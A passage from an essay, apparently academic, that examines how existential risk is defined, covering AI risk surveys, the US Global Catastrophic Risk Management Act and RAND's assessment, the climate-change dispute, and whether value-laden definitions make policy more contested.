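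Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models and found that their answers varied much less than people's. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk acknowledges, the models may be repeating published surveys from their training data. Like the researchers' answers, each model's answer was a single figure for extinction and disempowerment together, so it doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

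Asking people what worries them produces yet another kind of answer. Portfolio cites an open-ended survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise found that researchers mostly raised more immediate social problems. These findings don't contradict AI Impacts' medians, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening.

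### From catastrophe to extinction in the press

Journalists have often reported estimates for wider outcomes as if they were estimates of extinction. After the 2023 survey came out, Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered, and combines two versions of the question. The 5% was the median for AI advances in general, while the version about losing control had a median of 10%. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), also mentioned only extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that January were all variations on the same theme.

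Press coverage in September 2026 also conflated human extinction with broader categories of harm. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, asks whether AI will kill us all and cites in answer the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the death of 10% of humanity, an event that up to 90% of people could survive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a loss might lead to extinction, but it might also leave humans alive under machines they could not overrule.

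Some estimates refer to extinction but can't be compared because they cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two researchers who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk at about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A 50% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, but over a decade it is about 6.7% a year. Without a time limit, a reader can't tell whether Irving was more or less worried than Williams about the next few years.

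In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, which is probably the best-known estimate in the field. His definition includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, so the figure covers futures in which billions of people might be alive. The media have nonetheless repeatedly reported it as the chance of human extinction.

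Readers can't work out the probability of extinction alone from Ord's table of risks, because it divides the total of 1 in 6 by cause, such as AI or engineered pandemics, rather than by outcome. The probability of extinction would be 1 in 12 if it accounted for half of the total, and 1 in 60 if it accounted for a tenth.

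## The US law that defines existential risk as human extinction

Since December 2022, US federal law has defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. Under this definition, existential risk should be clearly distinct from wider kinds of catastrophe.

The definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill that June, and Congress passed it in December as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They had a year to send Congress the first report and must send another every ten years.

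### From the bill to the law

The table compares the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, as Portman and Peters introduced it in the U.S. Senate, with the text that became law.

| Term | Bill, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" |
| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization" worldwide | The risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide |
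| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that can cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or extinction | Threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

The drafters tied existential risk to extinction from the start. The change to "potential for an outcome" already appears in the committee's revised text of December 2022, which the U.S. Senate printed alongside the original. The new wording avoids using the word "risk" to define a kind of risk, but sets no minimum probability. Dropping "destroy" from the second definition probably changes nothing, because anything that destroyed civilisation would also harm it.

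The definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats", in the last row, changed most. The final version includes the failure of critical infrastructure, which in federal law means systems vital to the United States. It does not mention extinction or require worldwide damage. A cyberattack that disabled the American power grid might therefore qualify even if it harmed no other country.

Congress kept the bill's list of examples, which includes nuclear war, asteroid impacts, severe pandemics and "sudden and severe changes to the climate". Someone could cite this list to call climate change an "existential threat", or cite the definition two paragraphs earlier to deny that it is an "existential risk". Citing the list this way would stretch the text, since the Act defines catastrophic and existential threats together and does not specify which examples are which. The Federation of American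 Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which backed the legislation, was just as loose in applying "existential threats" to both pandemics and climate change.

The Act's definition of existential risk is descriptive, apart from the difficulty of deciding who counts as human, but its definition of global catastrophic risk is evaluative. To "set back" civilisation is to move it in the wrong direction, and people who disagree about whether a low-technology society would be a catastrophe will also disagree about which direction is wrong. Applying the word "significantly" also requires a judgement about how much harm is enough.

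The definition of global catastrophic risk, which is evaluative, matters more in practice because the section of the Act that orders the assessment mentions only that kind of risk. Officials could therefore consider a permanent dictatorship, which most people would agree harms civilisation. But dictatorship is not among the Act's examples, so someone would have to decide to add it.

### How RAND applied the definitions

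The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a US policy research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It is meant to inform further steps under the Act. FEMA must also add strategies for protecting civilians to its disaster plans and lead a national exercise to test them.

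Willis and colleagues surveyed alternative definitions before applying those in the Act. They describe Bostrom's definition and one from the UN's disaster-reduction office that covers both extinction and "the irreversible end of development". They also found that researchers disagree about what counts as extinction, with some saying humanity would be extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left.

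The RAND team, the first researchers to apply Congress's narrow definition, responded by partly widening it. They interpreted existential risk to involve well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. They also write that it involves an "unrecoverable end of human potential", which is Bostrom's concept and not the one Congress enacted.

A disaster that killed comparatively few people could still bring organised society to a halt. They thought an assessment limited to deaths would miss such a disaster, so they considered four kinds of consequence for each hazard.

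| Consequence | What the assessment considers |
|---|---|
| Mortality | The rough number of deaths, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more" |
| Ecosystem instability | Damage to the natural systems people depend on, how far it spreads and how long it lasts |
| Societal instability | Economic losses and failures of government |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of such things as bodily health, social ties and control over one's surroundings |

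The top row requires the fewest value judgements and the bottom row the most. Willis and colleagues took the idea of human capability from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and left its definition imprecise so that people with different theories could use it. This imprecision makes the category easy to accept but hard to measure, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same disaster.

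Willis and colleagues wanted an assessment that both sides of an ethical dispute could use, and keeping the four consequences separate also helped them avoid taking a side. Utilitarians may give priority to unlikely disasters because so many future lives are at stake. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that such reasoning leads to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one".

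They were also wary of relying on a single death toll. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both would meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths unless it covers only new events.

### Why probabilities are not the main result

According to Willis and colleagues, the Act calls for estimates of likelihood where these are "reasonably feasible and credible". They provide some estimates but do not make probabilities their main result, for two reasons. First, there is too little evidence for several hazards. AI is new, supervolcanoes rarely erupt, and scientists do not understand extreme climate change well. Asking experts for their best guesses would probably not solve this problem. Second, the team thinks the hazards differ so much that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

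The estimated annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption is 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2% over the thirty years the Act covers. An asteroid three kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 10 million years, or about a 3 in a million chance over those thirty years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. The summary gives no number for an AI catastrophe and describes the likelihood as "deeply uncertain".

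Most of these are also probabilities that something will happen, not that it will cause a global catastrophe or extinction. The team has low confidence in current knowledge of how a disaster might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction, but they point out that this does not mean the probability is low.

This caution is reasonable for AI, where a precise number could give a false impression of knowledge. But if an assessment calls a risk "low" without giving a figure, readers have to decide for themselves whether it is low enough to ignore.

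### A quarter of humanity

Willis and colleagues found no agreed point at which climate change becomes a global catastrophe or an existential risk. Some scientists look for the failure of particular natural systems, such as ice sheets. Governments have mostly used warming limits of 1.5–2°C. Activists often call climate change existential, partly on moral grounds.

The RAND team puts the chance of more than 2°C of warming this century above 90% on current trends, and the chance of more than 4°C at 1% or less. They consider 2°C catastrophic for some places but not for the world as a whole, while more than 4°C could cause much wider catastrophes.

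For deaths, Willis and colleagues cite the threshold for a global catastrophe in Kemp, Xu and colleagues' *Climate Endgame* (2022), which is the loss of 25% of the population, or about 80 million Americans or 2 billion people worldwide. They call this "a very high bar". One projection they cite, from a study of food production, is that climate change will cause 529,000 deaths a year by 2050. The table shows how long it would take to reach three thresholds if deaths continued at that rate.

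| Threshold | Deaths | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković's figure | 10 million | 19 |
| A tenth of humanity | 820 million | 1,550 |
| A quarter of humanity | 2 billion | 3,780 |

If slow losses count, climate change on this projection becomes a global catastrophe within two decades by the lowest threshold, but takes more than a thousand years by the 10% or 25% threshold. Replacing 25% with the more common 10% would therefore not change the conclusion.

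However, the projection is not a worst case. Willis and colleagues say that no published study has suggested a single climate event could kill a quarter of humanity. They also say there is no evidence of an indirect route to that death toll, such as a collapse of the world's food supply. But they warn in the same chapter that several climate hazards striking together, or triggering one another, could pose a global catastrophic or existential risk. Nobody understands these chains of events well enough to say how likely they are. They report annual probabilities of 0.25% to 50% for the failure of major crop-growing regions, depending on the region and crop.

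Their economic evidence also varies widely. Most studies project that climate change will reduce the world's output by 1–2% by 2100, but some recent ones project 10–20%, and a few project more than 50%.

They conclude that there is a "low, but not zero" probability that the warming projected for 2050 or 2100 threatens civilisation or human survival. This estimate combines two outcomes, as the AI surveys did with extinction and disempowerment, so a reader can't tell how much of the probability refers to extinction, the only outcome the Act calls existential.

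### The dispute over climate change

Two weeks after the assessment came out, the US political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. used it in *Global Existential Risks* to criticise the president and federal agencies for calling climate change an existential threat. He concluded from RAND's work that climate change is important and needs continued action, but "is not an existential risk". He also worried that concern about the climate might distract people from dangers that are existential.

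The evidence on deaths supports Pielke well, since even a century of the projected losses would fall far short of a quarter of humanity. His account of the wider risk is less complete. He describes the risks as local and regional, not global, and quotes the RAND team as saying that any one effect of climate change might not amount to a global catastrophe. He does not quote their statement, later in the same paragraph, that the combined effects of many climate disasters could amount to one.

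He also says that the assessment does not acknowledge the official use of "existential threat". He is mostly right, but a footnote records that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, called climate change an existential risk.

One reader commented under Pielke's post that Congress might now consider climate legislation from a "less urgent and more long range perspective". Pielke did not draw that conclusion, and it does not follow from the definition, because a problem can be urgent without threatening to kill everyone.

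Pielke had debated catastrophic climate risk with Kemp before the Act became law. Kemp and colleagues were concerned about indirect and cascading harm, such as a failed harvest that leads to conflict. They argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases, including societal collapse and human extinction. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such cases deserve study. But they thought that scientists and the public already gave them priority, and cited the prominence of an extreme emissions scenario in climate research. Kemp, Xu and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

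RAND found no published study describing a climate event on the scale of 2 billion deaths. That is reassuring if researchers have looked hard for such an event, but much less so if Kemp is right that they mostly have not looked.

The physical science does not clearly favour either side. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that climate scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable. But he adds that thawing permafrost could release methane, and that warming could pass tipping points beyond which it sustains itself.

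People also disagree about whose existence is at stake. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers an intermediate emissions scenario in which the world very likely warms by 2.1–3.5°C by the end of the century. Warming above 2°C could make coral atolls such as the Maldives and Kiribati uninhabitable, because waves would flood them often enough to spoil their fresh water. An islander who calls this an existential threat means that her country may cease to exist. Willis and colleagues similarly write that "existential losses" of some human populations are likely. The Act's definition does not cover this meaning, but people will keep using it.

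### What the narrow definition left open

The Act's definition removed one source of disagreement, because officials who follow it strictly do not have to decide whether a future without freedom or advanced technology would be bad enough to count as existential. But the dispute over climate change was mainly about how likely extinction must be, and how good the evidence must be, before a danger is called existential.

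The word "potential" leaves that question open. Read literally, it covers any danger with a nonzero chance of causing extinction. On that reading, climate change is an existential risk under the Act if any of RAND's "low, but not zero" probability refers to extinction. Almost anything else might be too, so most readers will want a minimum probability.

A cutoff based only on probability could exclude some of the hazards people most readily associate with extinction, such as large asteroids. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this century. The chance that a three-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in the same period is about 1 in 100,000, and the impact might not kill everyone. Any cutoff that excluded climate change would therefore also exclude asteroids of this size.

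Pielke could reply that the evidence about asteroids is much better. Geologists have found traces of past impacts, and astronomers can track the objects that might cause new ones, whereas nobody has shown how warming would kill everyone. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a standard of evidence that the Act does not set. Someone who fears false alarms will want stronger evidence before calling a danger existential than someone who fears missing a real one. Their disagreement is partly about values, even though both accept that "existential" means extinction.

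If the same strict reading excludes climate change because extinction is too unlikely, it may also exclude nuclear war. Willis and colleagues think nuclear war could kill billions of people but is unlikely to cause extinction unless someone sets out to kill everyone. They consider an attack with 50 small nuclear weapons on every city of at least 10 million people. Even on worst-case assumptions, the fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes after the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Yet few people would conclude that Congress could treat nuclear war as less urgent.

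## Whether value-laden definitions make policy more contested

Congress defined existential risk without evaluative words, and people still argued about whether climate change qualified. Critics of potential-based definitions often assume that the argument would have been worse if the law had referred to flourishing or desirable development. They may be right, but this is a causal claim, so it needs evidence about how people respond to different definitions.

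### What would count as evidence

Conflict over a definition could show up in several ways. Supporters of one party might accept an assessment that supporters of another reject. Governments might formally object, as they did in 1995 to the way economists had valued deaths from climate change. An agency might refuse to act on another agency's assessment. But all of these could also happen because people disliked the policy the assessment supported.

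An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would describe the same AI disaster to all participants but randomly vary the definition that makes it "existential". One group would read that existential risk means human extinction, and another that it means the loss of humanity's potential to flourish. Participants would then say whether the government should rely on the assessment. The figures below are invented.

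| Definition | Democrats who accept the assessment | Republicans who accept it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Flourishing, possible result A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Flourishing, possible result B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

In result A, the evaluative wording widens the gap between the parties by 20 points, which would indicate politicisation. In result B, it lowers support for the assessment by 20 points in both parties, making the assessment less acceptable but no more partisan.

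No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of value-laden definitions on how contested policy becomes. The available studies cover parts of the argument, such as how the public judges extinction and how people react to warnings about AI.

The argument that value-laden definitions make policy more contested can take at least four forms. People might reject an assessment because they don't share its values, or because experts seem to have decided a political question for them. Campaigners might stretch a vague term to cover their own cause. Officials might use talk of survival to justify exceptional powers.

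### Values that people do not share

Cremer and Kemp make the fullest case that the dominant definitions are unrepresentative. They trace these definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that we should sometimes choose whatever is best for the distant future). They argue that total utilitarians must be only a fraction of the 23.6% of philosophers who identified with consequentialism in a survey they cite. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

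These surveys describe only professional ethicists and members of a transhumanist society. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept the same ideas, and that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry that, because every moral theory has some implications that seem unacceptable, it is dangerous to let one theory with few adherents determine which risks everyone should take.

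Ord replies that people don't have to be utilitarians to care about existential risk. In *The Precipice*, he also appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a whole civilisation, such as prudence. Someone might think we owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they built, without believing that a larger population makes the world better. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why many moral theories would condemn extinction, but not why they would place most of what matters in the distant future.

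That is a good objection to strong longtermism but a weaker one to the definitions, since people can agree for different reasons that an event qualifies. The objection matters most for cases such as the low-technology society, where they disagree.

Surveys of the public give Ord some support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct within a century. In three samples of 143 to 251 people, 66–70% said it would be bad, 7–9% said good, and the rest said neither. The reasons for thinking it bad that respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Only the last reason concerns the victims alone, so many people evidently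 care about more than the number of deaths.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how much worse people consider extinction than a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. They adapted Parfit's comparison of wars and asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to extinction. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first step, because it kills four times as many people as the second. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, a judgement the paper describes as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

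Different groups received different versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded people that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
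|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues also asked people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Even in the basic version of the question, 86% of them (24 out of 28) found extinction uniquely bad, 62 percentage points more than among the British public. The researchers surveyed only 28 such people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, but the difference is still the most direct evidence that people committed to the field judge extinction differently from everyone else.

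In the utopian version, however, the difference shrank to 18 points, with 95% of the committed group and 77% of the British public giving the same answer. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about what the future will be like, or whether people thought about it at all, rather than about ultimate values. In a separate survey by the same researchers, Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

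The utopian version also avoids the hardest question about potential-based definitions. People read that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", so a transhumanist and a conservative could each imagine the future they preferred. They could agree that losing it would be terrible and still disagree about which real societies had lost it.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute article about the study, concludes that the public's views on extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about the subject. If so, asking people a single question cannot establish whether a definition represents public values.

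The results are also a problem for people who want to limit the definition to extinction. In the basic version, 77% of the British respondents and 81% of the Americans thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. A law that covers only extinction would focus on the step most of them considered less important. If a definition causes conflict whenever it departs from public values, an extinction-only definition should too.

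Humanities scholars have made a related objection. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for classing genocide as a "local" risk rather than an existential one. It argues that people who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. It also quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change.

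The same chapter objects that Bostrom's definition makes a posthuman future seem obligatory. Removing the word "desirable" and counting only extinction would answer this complaint but not the one about genocide, because the destruction of a people would still fall outside the definition. The critics object to how large a harm must be to qualify, and a descriptive definition also has to set a threshold.

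These writers reject Bostrom's definition because of its values, so its wording does lead to conflict among scholars. There is much less evidence that the public then divides over risk assessments along party lines. Coleman and colleagues and Schubert and colleagues studied moral judgement, and they published comparisons between countries and between versions of a question, but not between parties.

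### Experts who seem to decide political questions

People might share an expert's values and still resent the expert for imposing them. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in the political theorist Hélène Landemore's sense, where an elite is a group that has the power to make decisions and that random selection would be unlikely to produce.

Cremer and Kemp say that the field has deliberately sought influence, in response to the objection that researchers have no such power. A report by the UN Secretary-General discusses existential risks, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work while British prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, passes researchers' advice to the UK government. Wealthy donors pay for much of the work. In the 2021 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp count $196 million in grants from one funder, Open Philanthropy, for potential risks from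 AI, though not all of it was for existential risk.

This shows that a small group can influence policy, but a descriptive definition would not make the group any larger. Experts would still choose between 10% and 25% of humanity as the threshold for a global catastrophe, and most voters would have no say. Readers may even be less likely to notice the value judgement behind a number than the one in the word "desirable".

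Evidence about public trust mostly concerns companies. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. People who distrust AI companies might also distrust a risk assessment that the companies helped to write. But their reason would be the same whether the assessment measured deaths or lost potential, and few of them are likely to have read its definitions.

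### Terms that stretch

Calling a problem "existential" suggests that it should take priority over other problems, which gives campaigners a reason to apply the word to their own causes. A vague definition makes this easier to defend. If existential risk includes any great loss of potential, a campaigner can argue that inequality or falling birth rates qualify, and opponents may conclude that the term is only a way of asking for money.

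The incentive is strongest if attention is scarce, so that one cause gains only when another loses. Critics of warnings about AI have made this argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

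The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

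This weakens one motive for fighting over the word, at least where public concern is at stake. But budgets are limited, and a government can't spend the same money twice. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Campaigners might therefore win general agreement that a problem is existential and still face a dispute over funding.

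The word also seems to persuade the public less than campaigners might expect. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

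Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they measured how persuasive each theme was. Their method gives only relative scores, so one message has to come last even if all of them are convincing. They also compared subjects rather than definitions, and a message about losing your job differs from one about extinction in far more than its evaluative terms.

In the experiment, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. These low scores are closer to result B in the invented table, where an assessment loses support on both sides, than to result A. But no group saw two definitions of the same risk, so the comparison is only suggestive.

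Campaigners can stretch claims about probability as easily as claims about value, and the word "potential" in the US statute allows this. A drafter who wants to prevent it has to state limits for both.

### Survival and exceptional powers

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when an issue moves from ordinary politics to national security. In the standard account, usually associated with Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, a speaker presents something as facing an existential threat and asks for measures that would normally be unacceptable. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The issue may then pass to unelected military and intelligence officials.

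Cremer and Kemp fear that the study of existential risk could help governments make such claims. They call the tendency to respond to danger by asserting authority the "Stomp Reflex". One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and which supported a large surveillance network. Another is the threat of nuclear war, which led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster.

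These examples show that fear can expand state power, but they are poor evidence about value-laden definitions. The officials involved were talking about terrorist attacks and nuclear war, which can frighten people without any theory of humanity's potential. If talk of survival is the problem, defining existential risk strictly as extinction might make it worse, since the narrower definition sounds more like a matter of survival.

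A better argument concerns how much the future is worth. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosophers Peter Singer and Phil Torres, who warn that almost any action could seem justified if it improved humanity's chance of surviving to expand beyond Earth. On the low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, an analyst who values each equally would consider a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A government that accepted this reasoning could excuse terrible measures for a very small gain in safety.

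But the calculation depends on the analyst's ethics and would give the same answer under a mortality-based definition. An official could define existential risk as extinction, as Congress did, and still count 10¹⁶ lives when deciding how much liberty to sacrifice, so replacing the definition would not remove this danger.

A potential-based definition might restrain a government, because opponents of a surveillance programme could cite permanent tyranny as itself an existential risk. Under an extinction-only definition, they would have to argue that freedom is worth some additional chance of everyone dying, which is much harder to say in public. How often anyone would use the tyranny argument, or win with it, is unknown.

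### Public statements about AI

Public statements are a less controlled test, but they show how people react to real wording. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named extinction as the harm and did not mention flourishing, potential or a desirable future.

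People disputed the warning anyway. Hoes and Gilardi describe critics who consider existential risk from AI speculative and say that talking about it suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article from the same summer that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk", along with critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. These critics disputed the evidence, the priorities and the motives of the people giving the warning, rather than arguing that extinction might be acceptable. A descriptive definition leaves all three open to dispute.

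The statement nevertheless attracted a lot of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt so far to interest the press and public in the extreme risks of AI, but they found that few people searched online for "AI extinction" afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Most of the public therefore seems to have ignored the warning rather than rejected it for political reasons.

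In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. It called for a prohibition on developing such systems until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. A company could endorse the earlier statement's "global priority" without changing its plans, but endorsing the prohibition would commit it to stop building superintelligence. Any difference in how people received the two statements could therefore result from their different demands, or from the two and a half years of AI progress between them, as easily as from their descriptions of the harm.

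A fair comparison would keep the demand the same. The 2023 sentence would suit this well because *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used it as a survey question with a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers could give half of a sample the original and the other half a version that adds "or the permanent loss of human freedom", then compare the answers by party.

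### Costs, interests and party cues

Political conflict over risk has other well-studied causes. American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation* (2025) gives two explanations for why US political elites are divided over climate change. On the "intrinsic" view, beliefs about the climate have become part of political identity, and the two sides have grown steadily further apart. On the "instrumental" view, politicians use the issue strategically when events draw attention to it, so the division rises and falls. On either view, the parties could be just as divided over a hazard with a purely descriptive definition.

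Disputes can also begin with the proposed remedy. *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, from the newsletter outrageoverload, summarises research by Kafka and Campbell on what they call "solution spillover". When people repeatedly hear about a problem together with one side's solution, opponents of the solution may start to doubt that the problem matters. Someone who hears about AI existential risk only from people who want to halt AI development might come to dismiss the risk, however it is defined.

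AI policy in the United States is recent enough for researchers to watch it becoming contested. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It notes that early AI policymaking seemed bipartisan and identifies four potential triggers that could make it partisan. AI can thus be a partisan issue in one debate and not in another, which is hard to explain by a definition that stays the same.

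Party positions on AI remain unsettled. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that more conservative people tend to be warier of AI that would have large effects. Yet in the newsletter *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders describes a badly divided pro-AI coalition among Republicans in 2026 and an isolated pro-AI faction among Democrats. In *AIPolitics 19*, he predicts that AI will "activate existing cleavages", much as trade and immigration did. These are one commentator's readings of current politics, but they fit a dispute about who gains and loses better than one about the meaning of "potential".

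The public may be less divided over AI regulation than its representatives. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that, in polls, most Americans favour regulating AI. In a European analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal requirements depended more on whether people thought existing rules were adequate than on party cues, though ideology seemed to matter more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk. A value-laden definition could conceivably add to that effect, but the analysis did not compare definitions.

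The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act shows that evaluative wording is not enough to cause a partisan fight. Its definition of global catastrophic risk is evaluative, yet the Act had sponsors from both parties and became law. It mainly requires officials to write assessments and plans, so it places little burden on anyone who might have opposed it. This is only one case, and many members of Congress may never have read the definition, which was part of a much larger defence law.

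New York's AI law is further evidence of this. The harms it covered had numerical thresholds, but the governor still objected to the breadth of the duties the original act placed on developers.

On this evidence, costs and party loyalties explain more of the conflict than definitions do. The strongest remaining argument for blaming definitions is that they can determine who bears the costs. Suppose a law required companies to stop any project that posed an existential risk. If the law counted only extinction, it might affect a handful of AI developers and biology laboratories. If it also counted the loss of human flourishing, a regulator could apply it to social media companies, and a later regulator with different values could apply it to companies that refused to develop human enhancement. These companies would have a financial reason to fight over the meaning of "flourishing", and political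 parties would have a reason to care who appointed the regulator.

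## Whether risk analysis can be separated from value judgements

If a regulator's experts could assess existential risk without making value judgements, political parties would have less reason to care who appointed the regulator. Philosophers of science call the aim of avoiding such judgements the value-free ideal. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, quotes a standard version, under which nobody should justify a scientific finding by appealing to moral or political values.

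The ideal of value-free science has a political history. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers wanted to hold science above the "brutal cultural differences" of the 1930s and 1940s. They accepted that a scientist's culture might influence how she came up with a theory, but thought that only reason and evidence should justify it. Defenders also argue that in a democracy, voters and their representatives should set a society's goals, and that they can't do so if a few experts have already built goals into the findings.

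Under the value-free ideal as *Inductive risk* describes it, scientists should avoid value judgements as much as possible, but only in "genuinely scientific choices". A government can therefore fund research on AI instead of asteroids for political reasons without violating the ideal. It is harder to settle whether an analyst can get from the evidence to a finding without relying on values.

### Inductive risk

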